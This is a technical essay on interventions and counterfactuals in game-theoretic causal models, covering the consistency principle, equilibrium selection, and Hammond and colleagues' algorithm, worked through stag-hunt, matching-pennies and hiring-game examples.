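The selection function still fails if it also takes as input what the fixed player earns from each choice player 2 could make. Doubling player 1's payoffs in game B, to 4, 2 and −2, leaves player 2's equilibrium probability of heads at 2/5. In a game C where player 1 gets 3, 1 and −1, that probability is 1/3. But when player 1 is fixed at 1/2 and player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is q in both games. The function could tell them apart only if it also depended on payoffs from strategies that player 1 can no longer use.

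### What fixing a rule adds to an answer set

If we fix one agent's rule at its value in some rational outcome, that outcome is still rational. The inputs to the other agents' rationality relations are unchanged, so their rules are still acceptable. But the intervention can add outcomes in which the fixed rule is not a rational response to the other agents' rules. In Halpern's terms, what held in some solution containing that rule still holds in some solution, but what held in every such solution may not hold in every solution after the intervention.

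The hiring game shows how uneven the damage is. Suppose we fix the worker's rule at its value in each family of equilibria and tell the firm:

| Worker's rule | Worker's expected payoff in equilibrium | After fixing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends university | 5 | 5 |
| Half of the hard-working attend | 4 | from 1 to 4.75 |
| Everybody attends | 7/2 | 7/2 |

In the middle row, the firm was already indifferent about hiring workers who stay away. Once the worker's rule is fixed, the firm may hire them with any probability s, not just 4/5, and the worker's payoff is 1 + 15s/4.

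The bottom row contains a smaller failure. Under the best-response relation that Hammond and colleagues use, imposing the rule "always attend" leaves more rational outcomes than observing it, although they write that it leaves the same ones. The firm's probability of hiring a worker without a degree was at most 3/5 in the original equilibria, but with attendance fixed, any probability up to 1 is a best response. The worker's payoff is 7/2 either way, so their numerical answer is right. But if someone then secretly kept the worker at home, the payoff could be anything from 0 to 5, whereas in the original equilibria it could not exceed 3.

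### The consistency principle

Game theorists have studied a closely related requirement, called consistency, since the 1990s. Peleg and Tijs (1996) used it to characterize Nash equilibrium in *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Forms*. Peleg and Sudhölter (1997), in *An Axiomatization of Nash Equilibria in Economic Situations*, explain that if some players announce their equilibrium strategies and leave, the remaining players do not have to revise theirs. A solution, meaning a rule that assigns a set of strategy profiles to each game, is consistent if this holds for every game and every group of departing players.

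A pre-policy intervention that fixes the departing players' rules produces the same game that remains after they leave. Consistency is therefore half of composition, since it requires the old answer to be among the new ones but allows others. This connection is an inference from the definitions, as Peleg and Sudhölter discuss players leaving, not causal interventions.

Norde, Potters, Reijnierse and Vermeulen showed how demanding even this half is. Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, proved that equilibrium selection is incompatible with consistency and two other conditions:

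- One-person rationality: in a game with one player, the solution contains only strategies that maximize that player's payoff.
- Non-emptiness, possibly in a restricted form: the solution returns something.

Their result covers finite games in which players may randomize, and games with compact, convex strategy sets and continuous, concave payoffs, such as those in which players choose a quantity between fixed limits and face diminishing returns. In either class, a solution that meets all three conditions must return every Nash equilibrium of every game.

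Peleg and Sudhölter's proof of a similar theorem for a wider class of payoffs shows how this works. If we fix the strategies of all players but one, consistency and one-person rationality require the remaining player's strategy to be a best response. This holds for every player, so the solution contains only Nash equilibria. To show that it contains all of them, Peleg and Sudhölter take any equilibrium of any game and add players to build a larger game with only one equilibrium. Fixing the added players' strategies at that equilibrium leaves the original game and the chosen equilibrium. The solution must contain the larger game's equilibrium, so by consistency it must also contain the chosen one.

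Matching pennies does this for a single indifferent player, since games A and B are two larger games built around the same choice. A simplified version of Peleg and Sudhölter's construction does it for the stag hunt, where the equilibria at issue are strict. Each hunter has a gamekeeper, who predicts the probability that the hunter will hunt stag and earns more the closer the prediction is. Let p be the probability that the other hunter hunts stag, and s the prediction made by that hunter's gamekeeper. A hare is worth 3, and a successful stag hunt is worth 4.

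| | Keepers who hinder | Keepers who help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hunter's stag hunt succeeds | p − s, but at least 0 | p + 1 − s, but at most 1 |
| The same when predictions are correct | 0 | 1 |
| Only equilibrium | both hunt hare, s = 0 | both hunt stag, s = 1 |
| Chance of success after fixing s there | p | p |

Each valley has only one equilibrium because keepers predict correctly in every equilibrium. Fixing their predictions leaves the ordinary stag hunt in both valleys. A selection function that returns "both hunt hare" for the stag hunt then gives the wrong answer for the valley with helpful keepers, and one that returns "both hunt stag" gives the wrong answer for the other valley. Indifference is therefore not the only cause of the problem.

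One-person rationality only rules out strategies that are worse than the best, so it does not by itself require a solution to keep every tied strategy. The three conditions together imply that a solution must return all of a lone player's best strategies.

Composition has a counterpart in the other direction, which Galles and Pearl call reversibility. Applied to the hunters, it says that if forcing Hunter 1 to hunt stag makes Hunter 2 hunt stag, and forcing Hunter 2 makes Hunter 1 do so, then both hunt stag when nobody forces them. Galles and Pearl showed that reversibility holds in causal models that have loops but only one solution. In the stag hunt, however, reversibility also implies that both hunt hare, so a selection function that returns one equilibrium must violate it, even though the function satisfies composition.

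Peleg and Tijs's converse consistency plays a similar role, and together with consistency and one-person rationality it characterizes Nash equilibrium. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) characterizes it by removing strategies instead of players. One of its conditions is that a profile that solves two games also solves the game formed by merging them. If Hunter 1 has a choice but Hunter 2 can only hunt hare, the solution is for both to hunt hare, and the same is true with the hunters swapped. Merging these two games gives the stag hunt, so both hunting hare must solve that game too.

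### An exception for potential games

The theorem depends on which games the solution has to cover, because the larger games must belong to the same class. In a potential game, a single function gives every agent's gain from changing its own choice. Peleg, Potters and Tijs (1996), in *Minimality of Consistent Solutions for Strategic Games, in Particular for Potential Games*, found that the three conditions do not single out Nash equilibrium for several classes of potential games.

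The stag hunt is such a game. We can assign the value 0 to the outcome in which both hunt hare, −h to each outcome in which only one does, and 4 − 2h to the outcome in which both hunt stag. When one hunter alone changes strategy, that hunter's payoff changes by exactly as much as this value. Selecting the outcome with the highest value gives hare at h = 3 and stag at h = 1, as risk dominance does.

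This selection fully satisfies composition. If an outcome has the highest value, it still has the highest value when we hold some agents to their part in it, and any outcome that then ties with it was already tied before. But the method works only when a potential exists. In matching pennies, the players can take turns switching, each gaining from the switch, until they have gone through all four outcomes and returned to the first. A potential would have to rise at every step and still end at its starting value, which is impossible. The valleys with keepers have no potential either. An analyst who is sure that every intervention of interest leads to another potential game can have both a selection rule and composition.

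### What an analyst can give up

In other cases, we have to give something up. One option is to let the selection depend on the original game as well as the remaining one, so that player 2 continues to show heads with probability 2/5 after game B and 1/2 after game A. This is plausible for people who have been playing for a while, since the behavior of Brandts and Cooper's firms also depended on their history. But the order of interventions then matters. Suppose we start in game A, raise player 1's payoff for matching on heads to 2, let the players settle at game B's equilibrium, and then replace player 1 with the machine. Player 2 stays at 2/5. If we install the machine first and raise the payoff afterwards, player 2 stays at 1/2, even though the final payoffs, the machine and player 2's information are the same in both cases.

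We could avoid this by defining the original game as the game the players would face without the machine, given the current payoffs. Both routes then give 2/5. But raising the payoff of a player who no longer chooses anything would change player 2's behaviour, even though player 2's own payoffs and opponent stay the same.

Treating the replacement as a post-policy intervention is cleaner. If player 2 does not learn of the machine, their probability of showing heads stays at 2/5 by definition, and composition holds in every game with any number of agents. But the answer then covers only secret changes, and most policies are public. An analyst might treat an intervention as post-policy only when it changes nothing, and let agents adapt to all others. In game B, player 2 would then always show heads against a machine set to 49.9% and never against one set to 50.1%. The 40% at exactly 50% would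 come from assuming that player 2 knows about the machines with nearby settings but not about that one.

We can also change how the agents choose. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model of noisy choice, each probability for player 1 determines a single probability for player 2, so fixing player 1 at its equilibrium value always gives player 2's equilibrium value. In game B with λ = 100, player 1 shows heads about 50.1% of the time and player 2 about 40%. The extra 0.1 percentage points make player 2 favour tails. If an experimenter rounded the machine's probability to 50%, player 2 would also show heads 50% of the time, so composition holds in theory but would be hard to observe. With three or more agents, however, fixing one can leave a loop among the others that has several solutions.

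We could also avoid the problem by starting with a coarser answer. Dufwenberg, Norde, Reijnierse and colleagues (2001), in *The consistency principle for set-valued solutions*, extended the principle to solutions that return a set of strategies for each player, and found that these have desirable properties that single-profile solutions lack. In matching pennies, we could assume only that the players choose rationalizable strategies, as Kline and Tamer allow. Player 2 might then show heads with any probability, with or without the machine. Composition holds, but we no longer predict 2/5 in the original game.

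Finally, the analyst can accept that composition fails and report the interval. This is reasonable if we count the machine as a real change, because it replaces an opponent who would exploit a bias with one who would not. But applied researchers rely on composition when they use records of people who happened to receive a treatment to predict what giving it to them would do. Without it, we cannot use a thousand rounds against a person who shows heads half the time to predict how player 2 will play against a machine that does the same. An experimenter could test this by letting pairs play game B until they settle near the equilibrium, replacing player 1 with a machine, telling player 2, and checking whether player 2 still shows heads two times in five.

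## Counterfactuals: which equilibrium would have been played

Two hunters go after hares every day, and a hare is worth 3. Would they have hunted the stag together if a hare had been worth 1? A good answer should use the record of what the hunters actually did. In the greenhouse example, we inferred the seedling's vigour from a day's growth and kept it the same on the imagined day. In a game, we also learn something from the record about which equilibrium the agents were playing, and we have to decide how much of that carries over.

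### Pearl's three steps in a game

Hammond and colleagues adapt Pearl's method as follows:

1. Abduction. Take each rational outcome that could have produced the evidence, and update beliefs about the exogenous variables on the assumption that the agents were playing that outcome.
2. Action. Apply the intervention and work out which decision rules the agents could be using in the altered game.
3. Prediction. Run the altered game with those rules and the updated exogenous variables.

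Each answer therefore comes from a pair of outcomes. The actual outcome must be able to produce the evidence, and the counterfactual outcome must satisfy the rationality relations after the intervention. The two outcomes must also share every decision rule that the intervention leaves unchanged. Hammond and colleagues call these rules invariant. Each such pair gives one answer, though several pairs may give the same number.

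If the intervention is post-policy, the agents cannot adapt, so every rule is invariant and each actual outcome is paired only with itself. The difficult question of which rules are invariant arises only for announced changes.

### A worker who stayed away from university

The hiring game shows how the steps work when all rules are invariant. Suppose a worker did not go to university, and we ask what they would have got if someone had secretly sent them. This evidence rules out the equilibria in which everybody attends, which leaves two cases.

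If nobody attends university, staying away is no evidence about a worker's temperament, so the expected payoff is the same as for any worker secretly sent there. That payoff is 5q − 3/2, where q, the probability that the firm hires a graduate, can be anything from 0 to 1.

If half of the hard-working workers attend university, one third of the workers who stay away are hard-working. University would have cost a worker who stayed away 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 on average. The firm hires every graduate, so the worker's expected payoff from attending would have been 5 − 5/3 = 10/3.

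The answer set therefore contains every value from −3/2 to 7/2, including 10/3. Hammond and colleagues give only {7/2}, the payoff in the first case when q = 1, but their own list of equilibria allows every other q as well. Assuming that the firm always hires unexpected graduates would not remove 10/3, because graduates and non-graduates both apply in the equilibrium with that payoff, and the assumption only concerns applicants whom the firm never sees.

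Fox introduces counterfactuals with a similar question: if a lazy worker who didn't go to university had gone, would the firm have hired them? In these equilibria, the probability of hiring can be anything from 0 to 1.

More evidence can rule out some of the equilibria. Suppose the worker didn't attend and the firm rejected them. The firm hires everyone when nobody attends, so only the equilibrium in which some attend remains. In that equilibrium, the firm would have hired this worker with a degree, and their expected payoff would have been exactly 10/3 instead of the 0 they got. Before the firm decides, no worker there can expect to gain by attending, but a worker who has been rejected would on average have done better with a degree.

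The table gives the answers to several such queries, calculated from the same equilibria:

| What we know about the worker | What we suppose instead | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed away | Secretly sent to university | every value from −3/2 to 7/2 |
| Stayed away and was rejected | Secretly sent to university | 10/3 |
| Attended | Secretly kept at home | every value from 0 to 3, and also 4 |
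| Stayed away | Attendance compulsory, and the firm knows | 10/3 or 7/2 |
| Follows the rule "never attend" | Follows the rule "always attend", and the firm knows | 7/2 |

If attendance is compulsory, the firm can only respond to graduates by hiring them all. The query about a worker who stayed away still has two answers, because what we learn about the worker's temperament from staying away depends on which equilibrium was being played. If we know the worker's rule instead of a single decision, we learn nothing about temperament, so the only answer is 7/2. Hammond and colleagues also ask this last query and answer it correctly.

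### Two principles for linking the worlds

When the agents know about the intervention, some of them may choose new rules. Hammond and colleagues describe two principles for deciding which rules to carry over from the actual world.

Under the simplicity principle, no decision rules carry over from the actual game to the altered one, so any actual outcome can be paired with any rational outcome of the altered game. The evidence still updates beliefs about exogenous variables such as temperament, but not about which decision rules the agents would use after the intervention.

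This can waste information. Suppose the gardener on a flat wage lights the lamp every day, although any other habit would suit him equally well. A florist has to order a seedling before she knows whether the lamp was lit. The seedling costs 1, and she can sell it for 4 if the lamp was lit but cannot sell it otherwise. She orders one. Would she have ordered it if the cost had been 3?

If the gardener lights the lamp with probability q, the florist expects 4q from a seedling, so at a cost of 3 she orders when q is above 3/4. Under the simplicity principle the gardener's habit is no longer fixed, so q can be anything and the florist may or may not order. But a change in the florist's costs doesn't affect the gardener, who would still have lit the lamp every day, so the florist would have ordered the seedling and made a profit of 1.

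The closest possible world principle deals with this by keeping as many of the actual decision rules as possible. Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle in the main text because it takes less work and is closer to earlier research on causal models with loops. They give an algorithm for the closest possible world principle in an appendix.

### How the algorithm decides which rules to keep

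The algorithm needs the game, the evidence and the intervention, and it returns the list of invariant decision rules. Here are its steps, applied to the florist:

1. Replace any parameters that the intervention changes. A seedling now costs 3.
2. Keep every decision rule that the intervention neither sets directly nor reaches through a chain of arrows in the mechanised graph. This keeps the gardener's rule. The florist's rule stays open, because her costs affect it.
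3. Sort the decision rules into groups, so that two rules are in the same group if each depends on the other, directly or through other rules. Put the groups in order, so that each comes after the groups it depends on. Here the gardener forms one group and the florist the next.
4. For each group still open, list the rational outcomes of the actual game that fit the evidence. Then list the rational outcomes of the altered game that agree with one of these on all the rules kept so far. In both lists, the gardener lights the lamp every day.
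5. Compare the rules that would be acceptable for the group in the two lists. If they are the same, keep the group's rules too. Given a gardener who always lights the lamp, ordering is the florist's only best response at a cost of 1 and also at a cost of 3, so the algorithm keeps her rule.

The last step is needed because an intervention can reach a decision without changing it, as it does here. If the seedling had cost 5, the acceptable rule would have changed to not ordering, and the florist's rule would have stayed open.

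The algorithm as printed does not quite do this. Hammond and colleagues write the same parameter values on both sides of the comparison, but the first step has already replaced them with the new ones. At a cost of 5, both sides would then give "do not order", so the algorithm would keep the florist's old rule of ordering. No rational outcome at that cost contains this rule, so no pair would be allowed and the query would have no answer. In the accompanying explanation, which is clearer, the analyst keeps a rule only if the set of values it can take is the same before and after the intervention. This requires the old parameters on one side and the new ones on the other, and the results below use that version.

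### The hare hunters at a lower price

Suppose we know that both hunters always hunt hare at h = 3, which rules out the stag equilibrium and the mixed one. Under the simplicity principle, this knowledge has no effect on what we conclude would have happened if h had been 1. The probability of a joint stag hunt would have been 0, 1/16 or 1, the same answer we would give for a pair we knew nothing about.

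The closest possible world principle gives the same answer. The price of hares affects both hunters' payoffs and therefore both of their rules, so the second step keeps neither rule. The hunters' rules depend on each other, so they form a single group. In the final comparison, the hunters can hunt stag with probability 0, 3/4 or 1 at h = 3, and with probability 0, 1/4 or 1 at h = 1. These sets differ, so the algorithm reopens both rules.

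The sets of equilibria at the two prices differ only in the mixed equilibrium, which these hunters were not playing. If the rationality relation has each hunter choose the stag when the two animals are equally good, that equilibrium disappears. The only outcomes at either price are then both hunting hare and both hunting stag, so the algorithm keeps the hunters' rules and returns the answer that they would still have hunted hare. Whether the record counts therefore depends on an equilibrium that many people find implausible.

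Smaller changes in the price make the problem plainer. In the table, every entry is the probability that the pair would have hunted stag together, given that both always hunt hare at h = 3:

| How the two worlds are linked | If h had been 3, as it was | If h had been 3.01 | If h had been 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity principle | 0, 9/16 or 1 | 0, 0.57 or 1 | 0, 1/16 or 1 |
| Closest possible world principle | 0 | 0, 0.57 or 1 | 0, 1/16 or 1 |
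| Closest possible world principle, without the mixed equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the simplicity principle, a pair that hunted hare might have hunted stag even if nothing had been different, which violates composition. The closest possible world principle avoids this, but only when the intervention changes nothing. If the price had been a hundredth higher, which would make hunting hare slightly more attractive, the pair might have hunted stag.

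The principle does not do what its name suggests here. At h = 1, the equilibrium in which both hunt hare is clearly the closest to what the hunters did, but the algorithm never compares individual equilibria with the actual one. It keeps a group's rules if the set of equilibria is unchanged and reopens them otherwise. For example, in the version of the game where the stag may be in the north wood or the south wood, a pair might always hunt it in the north. Had there been no stag in the south wood, one equilibrium would have vanished, so the algorithm reopens the pair's rules and allows them to hunt hare, although nothing that mattered to them would have changed.

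### Staying put where possible

A simple alternative is to assume that agents would have kept playing the same equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium of the altered game. In terms of pairs, we match an actual outcome only with itself if it is still rational in the altered game, and otherwise with every rational outcome of that game. The hare hunters would then still hunt hare at h = 1, and the north-wood hunters would still go to the north wood. An intervention that leaves the game unchanged would also leave the outcome unchanged. If two stag hunters had faced a price of 5, they would have hunted hare, because that is the only equilibrium at that price.

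The rule gives no guidance for hunters in the mixed equilibrium, who hunt stag with probability 3/4 at h = 3 and can't keep doing so in equilibrium at h = 1. If we choose the nearest equilibrium instead, the answer depends on how we measure nearness. The equilibrium probability closest to 3/4 is 1, so they would be certain to hunt stag. But if we lower h gradually and follow the mixed equilibrium, they end up hunting stag with probability 1/4.

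The claim that players would stay at the same equilibrium is also a claim about how people behave, and experiments in which payoffs changed partway through support it only in part. The hare hunters resemble the firms that increased their effort when the bonus rose, since a less valuable hare gives them more reason to try for the stag.

The phrase "if h had been 1" also leaves open when h became 1. In the model of ten hunters who copy yesterday's majority, the group would almost certainly still be hunting hares a week after the price fell, but hunting stag a few centuries later. A counterfactual about an equilibrium therefore needs a date for the intervention, and the models described here do not include one.

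### What a randomised decision would have been

Even when we know every decision rule, a counterfactual can be undetermined if a rule involves chance. Suppose the gardener looks at the weather and lights the lamp with probability 1/2, whether the day is dull or sunny. Today was dull, the lamp was on and the seedling grew 2 mm, so its vigour was 1. How much would it have grown if the day had been sunny?

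Sunshine contributes 2 mm and vigour 1 mm, and the lamp would have added another if the gardener had lit it. Whether he would have done so depends on how he produces his probabilities of 1/2:

| How the gardener randomises | Chance that the lamp would have been on | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses one coin before looking outside and lights the lamp on heads | 1 | 4 mm |
| Tosses one coin, and lights the lamp on heads if it is dull and on tails if it is sunny | 0 | 3 mm |
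| Looks outside first, then tosses a new coin | 1/2 | 3.5 mm |

In all three cases, the gardener has the same decision rule, and a record of dull and sunny days looks the same. Many other mechanisms would also fit. If he spins a pointer on a dial and lights the lamp when it stops in a particular half, any half will do, and he may use a different half in each kind of weather. Hammond and colleagues point out that infinitely many deterministic mechanisms can typically produce the same randomised rule. Assumptions about rationality do not help to choose among these mechanisms, because such assumptions concern only the probabilities.

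Hammond and colleagues choose one mechanism by making two independence assumptions. First, an agent's random choice after one observation is no evidence about what it would have chosen after another, as with the gardener who tosses a new coin once he has seen the weather. Second, its random choice under one decision rule is no evidence about what it would have chosen under another. They therefore give each decision an independent random draw for every combination of possible rule and possible observation, and the agent takes the action drawn for its actual rule and observation. They prove that averaging over the draws gives back the original probabilities, so the construction leaves predictions and interventions unchanged and affects only counterfactuals.

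Another option considered was to let each agent choose its mechanism and the distribution of its randomness. This would have given decision rules a different form and allowed interventions on the causes of random events, which structural causal models exclude.

Independence between observations is a reasonable default for people who decide on the spot, but independence between rules is harder to accept. Suppose the lamp was on today. Would it still have been on if the gardener had used a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50? If he lights the lamp whenever his pointer stops in the first part of the dial, making that part slightly longer would certainly have left the lamp on. Under the independence assumption, the chance is only 0.51, as though we had not seen the lamp. Without any assumption about the mechanism, the chance could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.

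The same happens to hunters in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose both hunted stag today at h = 3. At that price, their rules and draws would have been the same, so both would have hunted stag. If the price had been 3.01 and they had played the new mixed equilibrium, each would have hunted stag with probability 0.7525 instead of 0.75. Since they choose independently, the probability that both would have hunted stag is only about 0.57.

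Hammond and colleagues propose these assumptions for cases in which we know nothing about the mechanism, but sometimes we know a good deal about it. In their hiring example, the firm uses an automated system whose program someone could read. If the program draws a number for each applicant before it reads the application, the applicant would have had the same number with or without a degree, and the independence assumption would be wrong.

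### What a probabilistic selection rule leaves open

A selection function that returns probabilities has the same gap, with equilibria in place of actions. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to a pair hunting stag together at h = 3 and 3/4 at h = 1, with the remaining probability on both hunting hare. If a pair hunted hare at h = 3, these probabilities don't determine the chance that it would have hunted stag at h = 1.

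The function gives the probability for each price separately, so the answer depends on how many pairs would have hunted stag at both prices. This share is at most 1/2, the share that hunts stag at h = 3, and at least 1/4, because 3/4 hunt stag at h = 1 and the two shares add up to 5/4. So between 1/4 and 1/2 of all pairs hunt stag only at h = 1. Since half of all pairs hunt hare at h = 3, the chance that one of them would have hunted stag at h = 1 is between 1/2 and 1.

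The difference would matter to a government that wanted to compensate hunters for the fall in price. A hunter whose pair hunts hare at both prices loses 2. If the pair would have hunted stag at h = 3 but hunts hare at h = 1, each hunter loses 3, and if the pair moves from hare to stag, each gains 1.

| Link between the two prices | Chance of stag at h = 1, given hare at h = 3 | Average change in payoff | Compensation for losers, averaged over all hunters |
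|---|---|---|---|
| No pair moves from stag to hare | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| The two prices are independent | 3/4 | −1/4 | 5/8 |
| As many pairs as possible move | 1 | −1/4 | 3/4 |

The average change is the same in every row, but compensation costs 50% more under the most expensive link than under the cheapest.

Randomly assigning one of the two prices to each valley would measure the shares of 1/2 and 3/4 very precisely with enough valleys, but it would not narrow the range. Each valley has only one price at a time, so we never observe what its hunters would have done at the other. We can change the price in a valley and watch how often the same pair switches from hare, but that is a different quantity if history matters.

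An added assumption can determine the chance that the pair would have hunted stag at the lower price. If each pair has a highest price at which it still hunts stag, a fall in the price of hares never moves a pair from stag to hare, and the chance is 1/2. If we instead treat the selection at each price as a new draw, as Hammond and colleagues do for randomised decisions, the chance is 3/4, and it makes no difference that the pair hunted hare.

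Recording more about the valleys can also help. Suppose half of them have a tavern where the hunters talk. If every pair with a tavern hunts stag at both prices, and the other pairs always hunt hare at h = 3 but hunt stag half the time at h = 1, the overall shares are still 1/2 and 3/4. Every pair that hunts hare at h = 3 then comes from a valley without a tavern, so its chance of hunting stag at h = 1 is 1/2. With other figures for the two kinds of valley, the same overall shares could give a chance of 1. Such records determine the answer only if they perfectly predict what a pair does at one of the prices. Otherwise, they just narrow the range.
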